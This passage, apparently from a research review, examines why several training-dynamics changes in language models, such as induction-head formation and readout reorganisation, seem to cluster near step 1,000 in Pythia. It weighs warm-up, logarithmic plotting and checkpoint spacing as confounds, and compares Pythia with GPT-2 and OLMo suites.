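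Share of training gives the closest match for the readout, but this is weak evidence because the OLMo 2 window doesn't stand out clearly from chance. Share of training is also an unlikely cause of early changes. Two runs planned for 300 billion and 3 trillion tokens would develop in the same way at first if they had the same data and early learning rates, because planned length can affect them only through choices such as the learning-rate schedule. Pythia's warm-up takes up exactly 1% of training, so the 1% mark and the end of warm-up are the same point in that suite.

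He et al. measure timing as a share of training when they point out that the readout reorganises at about the time induction heads form in large models, 1% to 2% of the way through. In the GPT-2 runs, induction heads began to form anywhere from 2% to 43% of the way through, so a similar percentage is weak evidence that the two changes are connected.

On the name task, the error appears at step counts that agree within a factor of two, while the token counts differ by a factor of five. This seems to favour steps over tokens as what sets the timing, but the GPT-2 and OLMo figures come from checkpoints where researchers found the error, which may not be where it was worst.

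The evidence on how batch size affects the timing of the n-gram stages is contradictory. In Michaelov and colleagues' comparison, the Stanford GPT-2 and Parc runs reached these stages in fewer steps than Pythia, despite their smaller batches. Induction heads should instead take more steps in those runs, about 800 compared with 400 in Pythia. But in Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models, which saw only about 33,000 tokens per step, smaller batches went with more steps, as they do for induction heads. The match with word frequency peaked near step 1,000 in these models, compared with around step 256 in Pythia. The suites also differ in training text and learning rate, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of batch size.

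### Why so much seems to happen near step 1,000 in Pythia

Researchers date several changes in Pythia to between steps 512 and 2,000: induction heads become measurable, the readout reorganises, verb agreement improves, and the match with word pairs peaks. Fehlauer and colleagues look for a common cause when they link reconvergence to induction heads. The shared timing alone doesn't establish one, because three features of the suite and of how researchers plot it would make even unrelated changes seem to coincide.

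Learning-rate warm-up is one influence on the timing of these findings. If the learning rate rises linearly until step 1,430, the sum of the rates is equivalent to 92 steps at the peak rate by step 512 and 350 by step 1,000. About three quarters of the total at step 1,000 therefore comes from the last 488 steps. Any measurement that depends on how far the weights have moved is likely to change quickly between steps 512 and 1,000.

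Another is the logarithmic axis on which researchers usually plot training steps. Consider an invented ability that improves as

$$1-e^{-t/1000}$$

The ability reaches 10% of its final level by step 100, 63% by step 1,000 and 95% by step 3,000. It improves fastest at the start and slows steadily. When training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, however, the curve looks almost flat at first and is steepest at step 1,000, so it resembles a sudden transition. The curve for a second ability that took twice as long to develop would be only slightly further to the right.

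The checkpoint schedule also changes at this point, from powers of two to every 1,000 steps. There is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a change at step 550 and one at step 950 would both first appear at step 1,000.

A better way to look for a common cause is to change the training recipe and see whether the timings shift together. Aoyama and Wilcox did this for the point at which a model's surprisal best predicts human reading times. In Pythia, that point comes at about 2 billion tokens, and earlier researchers had suggested that this amount of text caused it. In GPT-2 models trained with smaller batches, specialised attention heads appeared after only about 64 million tokens. The best match with reading times shifted earlier with them on three of four reading datasets, so 2 billion tokens can't be a general threshold.

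This doesn't show that induction heads caused the later decline in the match with reading times. Switching off individual heads had mixed effects, and the decline also began in one-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads. Training models with a penalty that suppressed specialised heads reduced the decline, which is stronger evidence that attention changes matter. These changes may therefore contribute as a group, even if no single head explains the decline.

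Changes that coincide in Pythia may also be far apart in another suite. For OLMo 2 7B, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 260, at least 30 times earlier than the readout's main reorganisation. They could form later than that, because the formula doesn't include the learning rate, which is only 13% of its peak at that step. Researchers could check this with existing checkpoints. If the formula is right, induction heads should be absent at step 150 and present by step 1,000.
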